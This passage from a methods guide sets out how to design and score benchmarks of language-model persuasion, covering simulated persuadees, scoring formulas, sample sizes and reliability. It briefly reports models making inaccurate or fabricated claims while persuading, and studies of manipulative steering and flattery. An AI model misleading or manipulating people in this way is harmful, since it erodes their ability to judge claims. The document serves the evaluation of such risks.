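In the original versions of three of the nine methods, each model played its own persuadee. The score then depends on how well the model resists persuasion as well as how well it persuades. Bozdag and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B were about equally effective persuaders, but that GPT-4o was over 50% more resistant to false claims. If each had been tested on convincing itself of false claims, GPT-4o would have looked like the weaker persuader. Similarly, if a developer trained the next version of a model to resist misinformation, its persuasion score could fall even though it was no worse at persuading others. Dementaviciute and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every model the same persuadee.

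A fixed persuadee or judge can still favour its own output. *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) used DeepSeek-v3.2 as both persuadee and judge while also testing it as one of ten persuaders. It came eighth for persuasive effect, which suggests no obvious favouritism, but another judge might have ranked it even lower. Dementaviciute and colleagues kept the tested models out of both roles, but couldn't rule out a preference for the style of models from the same company. Their first persuadee and judge came from OpenAI, which also made two of the tested models, and the replacements came from Anthropic, which made one. A judge from a company with no model in the test would reduce this concern.

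Judges may also prefer longer answers. The scorer for Rewrite Text learned from human choices, and length partly predicts those choices. When the researchers removed the effect of length, they got nearly the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.93. They did not report the same check for the methods that use GPT-4o as a judge.

Some simulated persuadees give in too easily, and a test can't separate strong models from weak ones if every persuader succeeds. Liu and colleagues left out requests for good causes because the persuadee could accept them without the persuader needing any strategy. Dementaviciute and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-mini agreed to almost all ordinary requests until they told it to resist.

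Telling the persuadee to resist spreads the scores out, but how high they are then depends on how firmly the instruction is worded. The instruction may also change how the models rank. In Reduce Meat, the persuader tries to get a simulated person to eat less meat. One persona is easy to persuade and the other is hard, and the models ranked differently with each (a correlation of -0.30). Testers can first try a few weak and strong models, adjust the persuadee until the scores are well spread, and then keep its instructions unchanged for later releases.

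### Whether simulated persuadees react like people

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compared models with people who had changed their minds on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and mark the replies that change their view. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had changed the poster's view and one that hadn't. Eight models then played the original poster and decided whether each reply had changed their view.

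The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, since half of the replies had worked. Their Cohen's kappa scores, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5.

The models also differed greatly in how easily they gave in. The published error rates imply that Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of the replies and GLM-4.7 about a third. The same persuader could therefore appear much stronger when tested against Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite than against GLM-4.7.

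The models agreed with one another considerably more than with people. If swapping GPT-4.1-mini for Claude Haiku 4.5 as the persuadee produces similar rankings, that is therefore weaker evidence that the rankings would hold for people, because the two models may share reactions that people don't have.

The low agreement with people doesn't necessarily make the benchmark unreliable. Predicting a stranger's reaction is hard, and Singh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people did little better than chance at similar tasks. If the persuadee's errors are random, they will largely cancel out over hundreds of conversations, and the benchmark can still rank the persuaders correctly.

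Systematic errors don't cancel out, however, and Chen, Chen and Li found several. Replies that introduced new material persuaded people more often but models less often. Confident wording helped persuade people but had no clear effect on models. The models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. Longer replies did better with both people and models, so a judge that favours length may sometimes be right.

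An earlier study by Breum and colleagues, which *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) summarises, had one model try to persuade another about climate change. It found that people valued factual knowledge more than the model persuadee did. The study covered only one topic and one model, but its result fits the finding about new material. A model that persuades people with unfamiliar facts may score too low with a simulated persuadee.

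Giving the simulated persuadee a detailed personality seems to help a little. Han and colleagues took real ChangeMyView discussions, removed the poster's last reply, and had a model write a new one. Their judge scored how persuaded the poster seemed in each version. With the real replies, these scores separated successful from unsuccessful persuasion at 96 on a measure where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. With the simulated replies, they reached only 60.5, or 66.9 if the model had a profile of the poster. The judge could evidently recognize persuasion in real replies, so the weak part was the simulated person.

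In a separate check, five people described themselves and held 50 conversations with one persuader model. The researchers then repeated the conversations with simulated versions of the same people. The average persuasion scores were close, at 4.94 for the people and 4.77 for the simulations on a nine-point scale, but the correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.45. Because the check used only one persuader, it doesn't show whether simulated people would rank several persuaders correctly.

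Bozdag and colleagues' simulated persuadees put three Anthropic models in the same order as the people in Anthropic's study did: Claude 3 Opus first, then Claude 3 Haiku, then Claude 2. This is some evidence that simulated persuadees can rank models as people do, but a random ranking of three models would match one time in six. A stronger test would run the seven models that Chen, Kalla and Le tried on people against a simulated persuadee on the same two issues, and it would need no new participants.

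## Turning responses into a score

After the conversations, testers must reduce the ratings, verdicts or payments they collected to one number per model. The formula they choose can determine which model scores highest, and it affects how the score changes when they test the next release.

### Average change in opinion

The treatment effect shows how much the persuader changed opinion beyond what would have happened anyway:

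treatment effect = average final rating with the persuader − average final rating in the control group

Hackenburg et al. and Chen et al. also adjust for initial ratings. If the persuader's group happened to start 1 point more favourable than the control group, most of that difference would remain at the end, and the adjustment removes it.

The change from before to after needs no control group:

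change = average of (final rating − initial rating) among people who met the persuader

The difference between a person's answers before and after a conversation shows how far their answer moved for any reason, including politeness and the effect of answering the same question twice. Its advantage is that testers can calculate it for a single conversation. Chen and colleagues used it to look for tactics that went with larger shifts in opinion.

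The timing of the "before" rating also affects the score. When Dementaviciute and colleagues ran Reduce Meat, the simulated person first reported its intentions after the persuader's opening message and again after the fifth. The score therefore excludes any effect of the opening message, which puts a model that makes its best argument first at a disadvantage.

Both averages can shift between releases if the share of initial opponents changes. A model that moves opponents by 15 points and everyone else by 5 scores 9 if 40% of participants start as opponents, and 11 if 60% do. The gap between opponents and everyone else can be larger in real studies. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions in their UK studies moved opinion by 15.9 points overall and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed.

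### Counting people who change sides

An average can't show whether anyone ended up with a different position. For that, testers count the opponents a persuader won over:

share crossing = initial opponents who end up in support ÷ all initial opponents

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people discussed UK policies by text with either an AI system or a human persuader. Of those who initially opposed the policy stance, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. The 48% includes people who would have changed their answer without persuasion, so it overstates how many the AI persuaded. Subtracting the share of initial opponents in the control group who switched to support would correct this.

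This measure depends on how many opponents start close to the midpoint. If a later sample contains more mildly opposed people, the same model will win over a larger share of opponents.

Some researchers report such counts as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the share of people who have it divided by the share who don't. If 20% of a comparison group change sides and 40% of the model's group do, the odds are 0.25 and 0.67. The odds ratio is about 2.7, although the share has only doubled. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) uses odds ratios to compare people who talked to a model with people who used flip cards. It counts strengthened beliefs separately from flipped ones, which can show patterns that a single average could hide. On health topics, compared with people who used flip cards, those who talked to an explicitly steered model were more likely to flip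 their beliefs, and those who talked to a non-explicitly steered model were less likely to strengthen theirs.

### Dividing by the room left on the scale

A persuadee who starts at 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 can rise by only one point. So that this limit doesn't make the persuader look weak, Bozdag and colleagues divide a rise by (top of the scale − initial rating) and a fall by (initial rating − bottom of the scale). The result ranges from -1 (complete opposition) to 1 (complete support) and shows how much of the available distance the persuadee moved.

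The division has odd effects near the ends of the scale. A persuadee that goes from 4 to 5 scores 1, the same as one that goes from 1 to 5, while one that goes from 4 to 3 scores only -0.33. A persuader that moves one persuadee from 4 to 5 and another from 4 to 3 therefore averages 0.33, even though average opinion hasn't changed. A persuadee that starts at 5 can only score zero or less.

Bozdag and colleagues give every persuader the same opening message and rating from the persuadee, so these effects apply equally to all models in a round. If testers later switch to a persuadee whose opinions start out more favourable, the formula corrects for the smaller room for increase, but the score depends more on small changes near the top of the scale.

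### The same answers with two different winners

In the invented data below, three groups of five people start with the same set of ratings, from 0 to 100, of a policy that the models argue for. Anyone who rates it above 50 counts as a supporter.

| Initial rating | Final rating, control | Final rating, model A | Final rating, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 10 | 45 |
| 20 | 22 | 20 | 45 |
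| 40 | 42 | 60 | 45 |
| 40 | 42 | 60 | 45 |
| 90 | 92 | 100 | 90 |
| **Average: 40** | **42** | **50** | **54** |

The models change places depending on the metric:

| Metric | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment effect | 8 points | 12 points |
| Change from before to after | 10 points | 14 points |
| Opponents who crossed | 50% | 0% |
| Average change divided by room left | 0.33 | 0.17 |

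Model B made the firmest opponents less opposed but didn't turn anyone into a supporter. Model A had no effect on those opponents, but it persuaded the two waverers to support the policy and moved the existing supporter to the top of the scale. That last shift was only 10 points, yet it contributes more than half of A's normalised score. A campaign about to face a referendum would prefer A, while someone studying whether models can reduce hostility to a policy would prefer B.

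### A real change of places

In Chen, Kalla and Le's August experiment, the order of some models depended on how responses were scored. On the minimum wage, xAI's Grok 4 had a larger effect than GPT-4.1 on the share of people who ended up on the chatbot's side (12.7 against 11.7 percentage points), but GPT-4.1 had the larger effect on the full five-point agreement scale (0.518 against 0.460 scale points). On the tuition policy, Gemini 2.5 Flash led GPT-4.1 on the yes-or-no outcome (20.9 against 19.0 percentage points), but GPT-4.1 led on the full scale (0.567 against 0.560 scale points).

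All of these gaps are within the margin of error. The two yes-or-no figures for the minimum wage each have a standard error of 0.011, so the gap of 0.010 between them has a standard error of about 0.016. On the full scale, the gap is 0.058 and its standard error is about 0.042. The experiment therefore doesn't establish which of the two models was more persuasive on this issue, but it does show that the scoring rule alone can change how models rank.

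The yes-or-no rule groups neutral answers with answers that disagree with the chatbot. If the chatbot moves someone from strong support for a higher minimum wage to neutral, that person counts as unmoved, while a shift from neutral to mild opposition counts as a full success. GPT-4.1 may have caused more of the movement that the rule doesn't count. The reversal comes from the half of the conversations in which the researchers told the model to argue with facts and evidence. In the other half, GPT-4.1 led on both measures.

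Yes-or-no scoring is also less precise. GPT-4.1's effect on views about the minimum wage was about 11 times its standard error on the yes-or-no outcome and 17 times on the full scale. But readers can understand a yes-or-no result without knowing the scale. Chen and colleagues had committed to the yes-or-no outcome in their analysis plan but published both versions. Publishing the individual answers as well would let later testers rescore an old round under a new rule.

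### Win rates and ratings

When a judge compares two texts, the simplest score is a win rate:

win rate = (wins + half of the ties) ÷ comparisons

A win rate shows how often a model beats a given opponent, but not by how much. In the invented data, testers could pair people who started at the same rating and count each pair as a win for the model with the higher final rating. Model A would win three of the five pairs, although B had the larger average effect. A high win rate also doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, because one text can beat another even if neither persuades people.

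An Elo rating puts models that have faced different opponents on one scale. The chance that model X beats model Y depends on the difference between their ratings:

chance that X wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rating of Y − rating of X) ÷ 400))

After each match, Elo raises the winner's rating and lowers the loser's, by more if the result was a surprise. The Bradley-Terry model uses an equivalent formula but estimates all the ratings at once from the full set of results, so the order of the matches doesn't matter. This makes it the better choice for a benchmark, where the models don't change between matches.

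Converting a rating gap back into a chance of winning helps prevent readers from overestimating it. Singh and colleagues report that their best model outperformed the more popular human tweets on some tasks, including two that they single out. The model led by 14 points on one and 2 points on the other, which is close to a tie in both cases because those gaps correspond to winning 52% and 50.3% of the time.

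Only the differences between ratings mean anything, so a model's rating can shift when the pool of rivals changes. Suppose an arena has three models rated 1,100, 1,200 and 1,300, and the testers keep the average at 1,200. If a new model enters 100 points above the best of them, the testers have to take 50 points off every model to restore the average, and the old models appear to have become less persuasive. Holding the rating of one unchanged competitor constant, such as the collection of human tweets, avoids this. It doesn't solve the problem of a new model that is unusually good against some opponents and poor against others, since a single rating can't describe such a model.

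### Scores that run out of room

*A Thousand Faces* (2026) has an unusually clear example of a ceiling effect, in which scores bunch so close to the maximum that a test can't separate weak persuaders from strong ones. It compares three methods, called Direct, Meta and Strategic, of getting the same DeepSeek model to persuade, and scores each by the share of conversations in which the simulated persuadee gives in.

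| Benchmark | Direct | Meta | Strategic |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSPIRED | 99.3% | 98.7% | 100% |
| DailyPersuasion | 78.1% | 78.4% | 89.1% |
| CToMPersu | 80.0% | 81.0% | 91.8% |
| ATF-Persu, the paper's own benchmark | 19.5% | 21.5% | 37.4% |

The Strategic method improved on Direct by only 0.7 points on INSPIRED, where it reached the maximum score, but by 17.9 points on ATF-Persu. A developer who tested successive releases on INSPIRED might wrongly conclude that persuasiveness had levelled off. The lower scores on ATF-Persu leave room to measure a better persuader, but they don't show that the benchmark is more realistic, because the two use different persuadees and rules.

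Win rates flatten in the same way. By the Elo formula, a model that improves from 50% to 59% against a fixed opponent gains about 63 rating points, while the same 9-percentage-point improvement from 90% to 99% adds about 417.

A percentile among human-written arguments has the same problem. OpenAI has published results in this form. The formula is:

percentile = 100 × human arguments less persuasive than the model's ÷ all human arguments in the collection

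A percentile score is an easily understood comparison between a model and the people who wrote the collection of human arguments. But suppose the quality of those arguments follows a bell curve and each new release improves by one standard deviation (a measure of how much their quality varies). Starting from the average, the releases would score at about the 50th, 84th, 98th and 99.9th percentiles. The gains shrink from 34 points to 14 and then to 2, although each release improved by the same amount. The percentile also depends on who wrote the human arguments. A model that beats 90% of casual forum posts might beat far fewer arguments by professional speechwriters.

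Testers can keep a percentile informative for longer by adding stronger human arguments, but the new figures can't be compared with the old ones. A better option is to store the judges' individual comparisons and also report a rating with no upper limit. Even a rating becomes imprecise once a model wins almost every comparison, so the test eventually needs stronger opponents.

### Money given

Donations measure behaviour instead of opinion:

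effect on giving = average amount given with the persuader − average amount given in the control group

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 or professional canvassers ask people to donate to Save the Children. Each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a non-political chat, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

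The average amount given is the share of people who give multiplied by the average gift among those who do. The share who gave was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and the AI's givers gave 12.9 pence more on average. Most of the AI's 14.7 pence lead in the average amount must have come from larger gifts, because six more givers in every hundred could add at most 6 pence per person. The average among givers is harder to interpret, because random assignment makes the full groups comparable but not the people in each who chose to give.

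Scores based on donations depend on the stakes. People may give away a £1 bonus they have just received more easily than £1 of their own, and nobody in this experiment could give more than £1. If a later round offered a £5 bonus, neither the amount in pence nor the percentage of the bonus would be directly comparable with the earlier results. Inflation and the choice of charity would also affect the result over several years.

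### Comparing a model with human persuaders

A human comparison can take the form of a difference or a ratio:

lead over humans = effect of the model − effect of the human persuaders

ratio to humans = effect of the model ÷ effect of the human persuaders

Both measures depend on which humans take part. The table gives the results of Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues for opinions on UK policies. The ratios are calculated from the other two columns.

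| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead | Ratio of AI to human effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 4.7 points | 8.2 points | 2.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points | 1.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points | 1.8 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points | 1.6 |

The AI's effect is about 13 points in every row. A developer who used laypeople as the baseline for one release and elite debaters for the next could report a fall from 2.7 to 1.6 times human persuasiveness with no change in the model. Even with the same debaters, the AI's lead over them depends on which AI conversations are included. It was 4.6 points when the researchers pooled AI results from several studies and 6.0 points when they used only those from the debaters' own study.

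Ratios are especially unstable when the human effect is small. The claim that AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers at raising money comes from dividing the AI's effect, 21.3 pence, by the canvassers' effect, 6.6 pence. But the 95% confidence interval for the canvassers' effect (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. Dividing 21.3 by those two values gives ratios of about 14 and 1.8. The interval for the AI's lead, from 11.3 to 18.1 pence, is much more informative. Readers can't work out the lead or the two effects from a ratio alone, so testers should report all three, which also lets readers calculate the ratio.

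Using a lead as the score also has a weakness, because the lead shrinks when there is less room for persuasion. The AI's lead over all human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who started fairly opposed (at the 25th percentile of initial agreement) and 3.7 among those who started fairly favourable (at the 75th). The researchers suggest that the people who already agreed may have had less room to move.

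### Reporting accuracy beside persuasion

None of these metrics records whether the persuader told the truth. To check this in the UK studies, Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o list the checkable claims in each message, and a version with web search rated each claim from 0 to 100. A claim counted as accurate if it scored above 50:

accuracy = accurate claims ÷ all checkable claims

They calculated this share for each conversation and then averaged it for each model, leaving out conversations with no checkable claims. Two professional fact-checkers also rated a sample of 198 messages. Their average accuracy ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of the grading model, which is high enough to compare groups of conversations, though individual verdicts may be wrong.

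In several comparisons, the more persuasive version was also less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. When the researchers told the March version to argue with facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. A benchmark that scored only persuasion would have ranked the March version higher without showing that it was less accurate.

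The persuasion doesn't seem to come from the false claims. When the researchers told Llama-3.1-405B to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but its persuasiveness didn't increase. That rise is small, so the test is weak. The number of claims mattered more. In the later experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, the number of checkable claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between groups, and the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Participants were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. Their impression that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

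A model can become more accurate without becoming less persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues trained open models on successful conversations, accuracy rose by 4.9 points and persuasiveness stayed about the same. In the later experiments, some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders. Testers can't infer a model's accuracy from its persuasion score, so they have to measure accuracy each time.

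Benchmarks should also report the number of inaccurate claims per conversation, because the percentage of claims that are inaccurate doesn't show how many claims a model makes. In the most persuasive conditions of the UK studies, models made 22.1 claims per conversation and 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% on average. Multiplying these figures gives roughly 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation instead of 0.9, which is about a sevenfold increase even though the percentage didn't quite double.

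Accuracy scores can drift between rounds as well. A newer fact-checking model may be stricter, and the web pages it searches will have changed. Testers can check for this by storing a few hundred claims from the first round and having the new fact-checker rate them again.

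## Deciding how many participants or runs are needed

A few hundred participants are enough to show that a model persuades people. Showing that it persuades better than another model can take tens of thousands, because two good models usually differ much less from each other than from a control group. The number of participants needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference to be detected, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people.

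### Participants per model

The usual formula for the number of participants per model is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance × (1 − R²) ÷ difference²

The difference is the smallest gap between two models that the testers want to detect. The variance measures how widely people's final answers are spread. For a yes-or-no outcome, the variance equals p × (1 − p), where p is the share who say yes, so it is highest, at 0.25, when p is 50%. R² is the share of the variance that people's earlier answers explain. The factor of 2 accounts for chance error in both models' averages.

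The other two numbers set the risk of a wrong conclusion. With 1.96, testers will wrongly report a difference 5% of the time if the models are equally persuasive. With 0.84, they have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of the chosen size, which is called the power of the test. Raising the power to 90% means replacing 0.84 with 1.28, which adds about a third to the sample.

To detect a gap of 2 percentage points on a yes-or-no outcome near 50%, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.0004, or 9,800 people per model. If the answers to one extra question at the start of the survey explain half the variance in the outcome, 4,900 people per model are enough.

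| Gap to detect | People per group, R² = 0 | People per group, R² = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 points | 200 | 100 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 780 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 4,900 |
| 1 point | 39,200 | 19,600 |

The first row shows roughly the gap between a current chatbot and a control group. The last two rows are more typical of the gap between neighbouring models in a ranking.

Published studies planned for sample sizes close to those the formula gives. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), a study of how readily chatbots flatter their users, calculated that telling 50% from 57% takes 796 observations per condition, and the formula gives 800. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) aimed for 90% power to detect a gap of 0.15 standard deviations, assuming an R² of 0.5. Its simulations pointed to 500 people per group, and the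 formula gives about 470. The study needed 2,000 people for its four groups but recruited 2,500 because the researchers expected to exclude some.

That gap of 0.15 equaled a quarter of the chatbot's effect in a pilot, and the researchers admit that they had no scientific justification for choosing it. If someone will act on a benchmark's result, testers can better justify their choice by basing it on how much more persuasive a new release would have to be before the developer handled it differently. They can then plan to detect a gap of that size.

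A sample that is large enough for one question can also be far too small for another. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) planned for 731 people in five groups, about 146 per group, with 95% power to test whether the groups differ at all. By the formula, the smallest gap this sample can reliably detect between any two groups is about a third of a standard deviation.

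The formula doesn't fit designs in which each participant answers several questions, because answers from the same person tend to be alike. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) used such a design. It used data from a 35-person pilot to simulate the full experiment 1,000 times with an assumed effect, and counted how often the planned analysis detected that effect. The simulations showed that asking each person ten questions instead of five was an efficient way to gain power.

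### What 630 people per model can separate

In the November experiment by Chen and colleagues, about 630 people discussed the minimum wage with each model. GPT-5's effect was 14.5 points and Gemini 3's was 13.6, each with a standard error of 1.4. Both effects are about ten times their standard error, so there is no real doubt that both models changed opinions.

GPT-5 leads Gemini 3 by only 0.9 points. Each model's estimate has a standard error of 1.4 points, so if the two errors were independent, the standard error of the gap would be √(1.4² + 1.4²), or 2.0 points. But both models were compared with the same control group, whose error cancels when one estimate is subtracted from the other. The control group was about as large as each model's group, so the gap's standard error is probably nearer 1.4 points. Even then, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's lead runs from −1.8 to 3.6 points.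 If GPT-5 really were 0.9 points better, a repeat of the experiment would put Gemini 3 ahead about a quarter of the time.

Multiplying the standard error of a gap by 2.8 (1.96 + 0.84) gives the smallest gap that an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting. In this experiment, that gap is about 4 points. Detecting a gap of 0.9 points would take roughly 19 times as many people, or 12,000 per model. With a variance of 0.25, the formula would give 48,000 per model, but the variance here was lower because everyone initially disagreed with the chatbot and most people didn't switch sides.

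The UK experiments were large enough to detect smaller differences between models. Hackenburg and colleagues measured an effect of 11.76 points for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o and 10.51 for GPT-4.5. They report a p-value of .004 for the gap, meaning that if the two models were equally persuasive, chance would produce a gap at least this large 0.4% of the time. This implies that the gap has a standard error of about 0.4 points. Grok-3 (9.05) and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o (8.62) were only about 0.4 points apart, so even an experiment of this size can't establish which of those two was more persuasive.

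### Issues are also a sample

Adding participants makes the result for the tested issues more precise, but it doesn't show whether the same model would be more persuasive on other issues. Most readers of a persuasion benchmark want to know about persuasion in general.

*Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024) estimated that the average effect of a single persuasive message varies across political issues with a standard deviation of 2.32 points. A score from one randomly chosen issue would therefore typically differ from the average over all issues by about 2.3 points, however many people took part. The typical error falls to 0.7 points with ten issues and to less than 0.1 with 700.

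If all the models argue about the same issues, an easy issue raises every score and has little effect on the comparison. The comparison is less reliable when some models are better suited to certain issues. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4.5's lead over two other models in the November experiment, calculated from the published effects.

| Issue and side argued | Lead over GPT-5 | Lead over Grok 4 |
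|---|---|---|
| Tuition policy, for | 8.9 points | 12.3 points |
| Tuition policy, against | −2.0 points | 2.2 points |
| Higher minimum wage, for | 2.6 points | 6.8 points |
| Higher minimum wage, against | 2.2 points | 6.0 points |
| **Average** | **2.9 points** | **6.8 points** |

Claude beat Grok in all four cases, which is decent evidence that it would do so on other issues. Its average lead over GPT-5 comes mostly from one case, and with only four cases, that lead could easily disappear on a different set of issues.

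Chen and colleagues accounted for this variation when they combined the four cases. They had planned to use a method that assumes each model has one true effect everywhere, but switched to one that lets the effect differ by issue and side. The standard errors rose from 1.4 points for the minimum wage alone to between 2.9 and 5.1 points for the combined scores, even though the combined scores use twice as many people. The larger errors better reflect the uncertainty in a claim about political persuasion in general. Adding issues would reduce them, but recruiting more people would barely help.

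Testers can also check whether a result depends on a single issue by repeating the analysis with each issue left out in turn, as *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) does. With only two issues, this check isn't much use because each repeat includes only one issue.

### Runs in an automatic test

In an automatic test, the sample consists of items, such as claims, codewords or scenarios. Dementaviciute and colleagues chose the number of items for their nine methods with a formula for reliability, which says how much of the variation in the scores reflects real differences between models:

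reliability = between-model variance ÷ (between-model variance + within-model variance ÷ n)

The between-model variance measures how much the models' true averages differ. The within-model variance measures how much one model's score changes from item to item, and n is the number of items. A reliability of 1 would mean that chance played no part in the scores. Setting the formula equal to 0.90, the researchers' target, and solving for n gives

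n = 9 × within-model variance ÷ between-model variance

If the within-model variance were 0.12 and the between-model variance 0.01, for example, the test would need 108 items.

The researchers first ran each method on five models with twenty items to estimate the two variances. Three of the models ranged from weak to strong, and the other two, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B, were close in ability. Five models give only a rough estimate of the between-model variance, so the researchers multiplied n by 1.5 where the budget allowed.

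Afterwards they checked each method's reliability. They split its items into two halves, correlated the models' scores between the two halves, and corrected for each half being shorter than the full test. They repeated this with 100 random splits. Eight methods scored between 0.82 and 0.99, above the conventional minimum of 0.80. Mislead Debate, the method with the tight limit on message length, reached only 0.74.

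Reliability depends on which models are being compared. Fifteen models ranging from very small to the most advanced have a large between-model variance, so relatively few items will put them in a stable order. Successive releases of one model are much more alike. If their true scores were spread half as widely, the between-model variance would be a quarter as large, and the test would need four times as many items to be equally reliable. A developer therefore can't assume that a test with a published reliability of 0.90 will be as reliable for comparing the developer's last three releases.

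Even at 0.90, the test may still be unable to separate neighbours in the ranking. Each score has a standard error of a third of the standard deviation between models, so two models must be about 0.9 standard deviations apart before their gap is clearly more than chance, or somewhat less if they were tested on the same items. If the scores of fifteen models follow a bell curve, neighbours in the middle are typically less than 0.2 standard deviations apart.

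### Counting the same item more than once

An automatic test can provide much less evidence than its number of outputs suggests. False Claim produces 1,320 paragraphs per model, but they cover only 120 questions, each with eleven persuasion strategies. A model that has trouble with one question will probably have trouble with it under several strategies. Dementaviciute and colleagues therefore treated each question's eleven paragraphs as one unit when they calculated confidence intervals. Similarly, Benign Request has 150 conversations but only 30 scenarios, and Rationale has 100 argument pairs from 20 debate topics.

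Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared ordinary standard errors with clustered ones, which allow for related items, on general tests of language models. The clustered errors were 3.05 times as large on a reading test with several questions about each passage, and 1.88 times as large on a test that asks the same maths questions in several languages. A standard error that is a third of the correct size makes a test look as if it had nine times as much data.

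Running each item several times has a similar limit. In an example from Miller, the smallest gap between two models that a 198-item test can detect is 13.2 points if each model answers every item once, and 7.5 points if each answers ten times. By the same formula, no number of repeats could bring this below about 6.6 points, because the remaining error comes from the choice of items. MakeMePay is an extreme case. Its 250 games all use the same con, so they give a precise average for that con but don't show how the models would do with a different one.

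Giving every model the same items makes the comparison more precise without extra testing. Testers can then subtract one model's score from the other's on each item and average the differences, which largely cancels out variation in item difficulty. Miller calculates that about 970 items would be enough to detect a 3-point gap this way, under assumptions he calls fictional but reasonable.

### Reading a ranking

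A league table without confidence intervals makes every gap look real. On the minimum wage, the November ranking was Claude Sonnet 4.5 (16.7 points), GPT-5 (14.5), Gemini 3 (13.6) and Grok 4 (10.7). Of the six pairwise gaps, only Claude's lead over Grok is clear, and GPT-5's lead over Grok is borderline. Testers should publish an interval for each gap as well as for each score, because readers can't calculate a gap's exact error from the individual intervals when the models share a control group or a set of items.

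The top-ranked model's score is probably inflated by chance. If several models are about equally persuasive, the one with the most favourable chance error ranks first, and its score will tend to fall on a retest. A comparison between two rounds is affected by this inflation as well as by the separate errors of each round.

Comparing more models also creates more chances of a false positive. Fifteen models make 105 pairs, so if all were equally persuasive, testers who used the usual 5% threshold would find about five "significant" differences. Holm's procedure corrects for this. Testers sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. *evalci* (2026), a free software library for comparing language models, applies the correction to every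 pair of models, so that testers can't correct only for the comparisons they choose to report.

Correcting for multiple comparisons can make a seemingly significant result non-significant. Dementaviciute and colleagues tried eighteen ways of grouping their methods to explain why the rankings disagreed. The best grouping had a p-value of 0.021, which would normally count as significant, but it rose to 0.23 after they corrected for the eighteen attempts.

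When testers compare whole rankings, the number of models is also a sample size. Two unrelated rankings of fifteen models will have a rank correlation between −0.52 and 0.52 about 95% of the time. With seven models, the number that Chen and colleagues tested on people, a correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant. An automatic test could therefore agree fairly well with their results by chance, and adding more conversations per model would not change that.

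## Choosing the models, prompts and settings

A large sample gives a precise score, but only for the model with the prompt and settings the testers used. The same model can score very differently with another prompt or another limit on the length of its replies. Testers can use the same settings for every model, so that a gap between two models can't come from different settings, but the shared settings can still suit one model better than another. Alternatively, testers can choose settings for each model, such as the developer's defaults or whichever work best. The scores are then closer to what users would get, but a gap between two models includes the effect of their settings.

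### Which models, and how many

The choice of models depends on the research question. Chen and colleagues were interested in the risk from the best products on the market, so they tested the most advanced model available from each of four companies. A selection like this goes out of date quickly. New models came out soon after the August experiment, so the researchers ran another in November, but Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 too late that month to be included.

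Comparing products can't show why one model persuades better than another, because the models differ in size, training data and post-training all at once. To isolate the effect of size, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the same chat training to a set of open models (those whose weights anyone can download). Among these, larger models were more persuasive. The researchers found no reliable relationship between size and persuasiveness among models that developers had post-trained in their own ways.

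When participants are limited, a developer deciding whether to release a model may learn more from testing just that model and its predecessor on many people than from testing ten models on a few hundred people each. Automatic tests can include more models. Dementaviciute and colleagues wanted to compare whole rankings, so they followed published advice to use at least ten models. They used fifteen, from four countries, ranging from 3 billion parameters to at least a trillion.

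### Snapshots, aliases and stored copies

Testers should use a snapshot if the developer offers one, because the model behind an alias can change without notice. An alias is reasonable when testers want to know what the public is getting now. In that case, they should record the test dates and finish quickly, so that participants in the first and last weeks are less likely to talk to different models.

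A developer can withdraw a snapshot, but testers can store the weights of an open model and run it years later. Dementaviciute and colleagues ran ten of their fifteen models on their own computers. Including at least one such model in every round, even one that's no longer among the most persuasive, takes little extra work and lets testers still compare rounds if developers withdraw the other models.

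### How much the prompt matters

Hackenburg and colleagues assigned each conversation at random to one of eight prompts. The plain prompt simply told the model to be as persuasive as possible. Six others recommended an approach:

- giving facts and evidence
- telling stories
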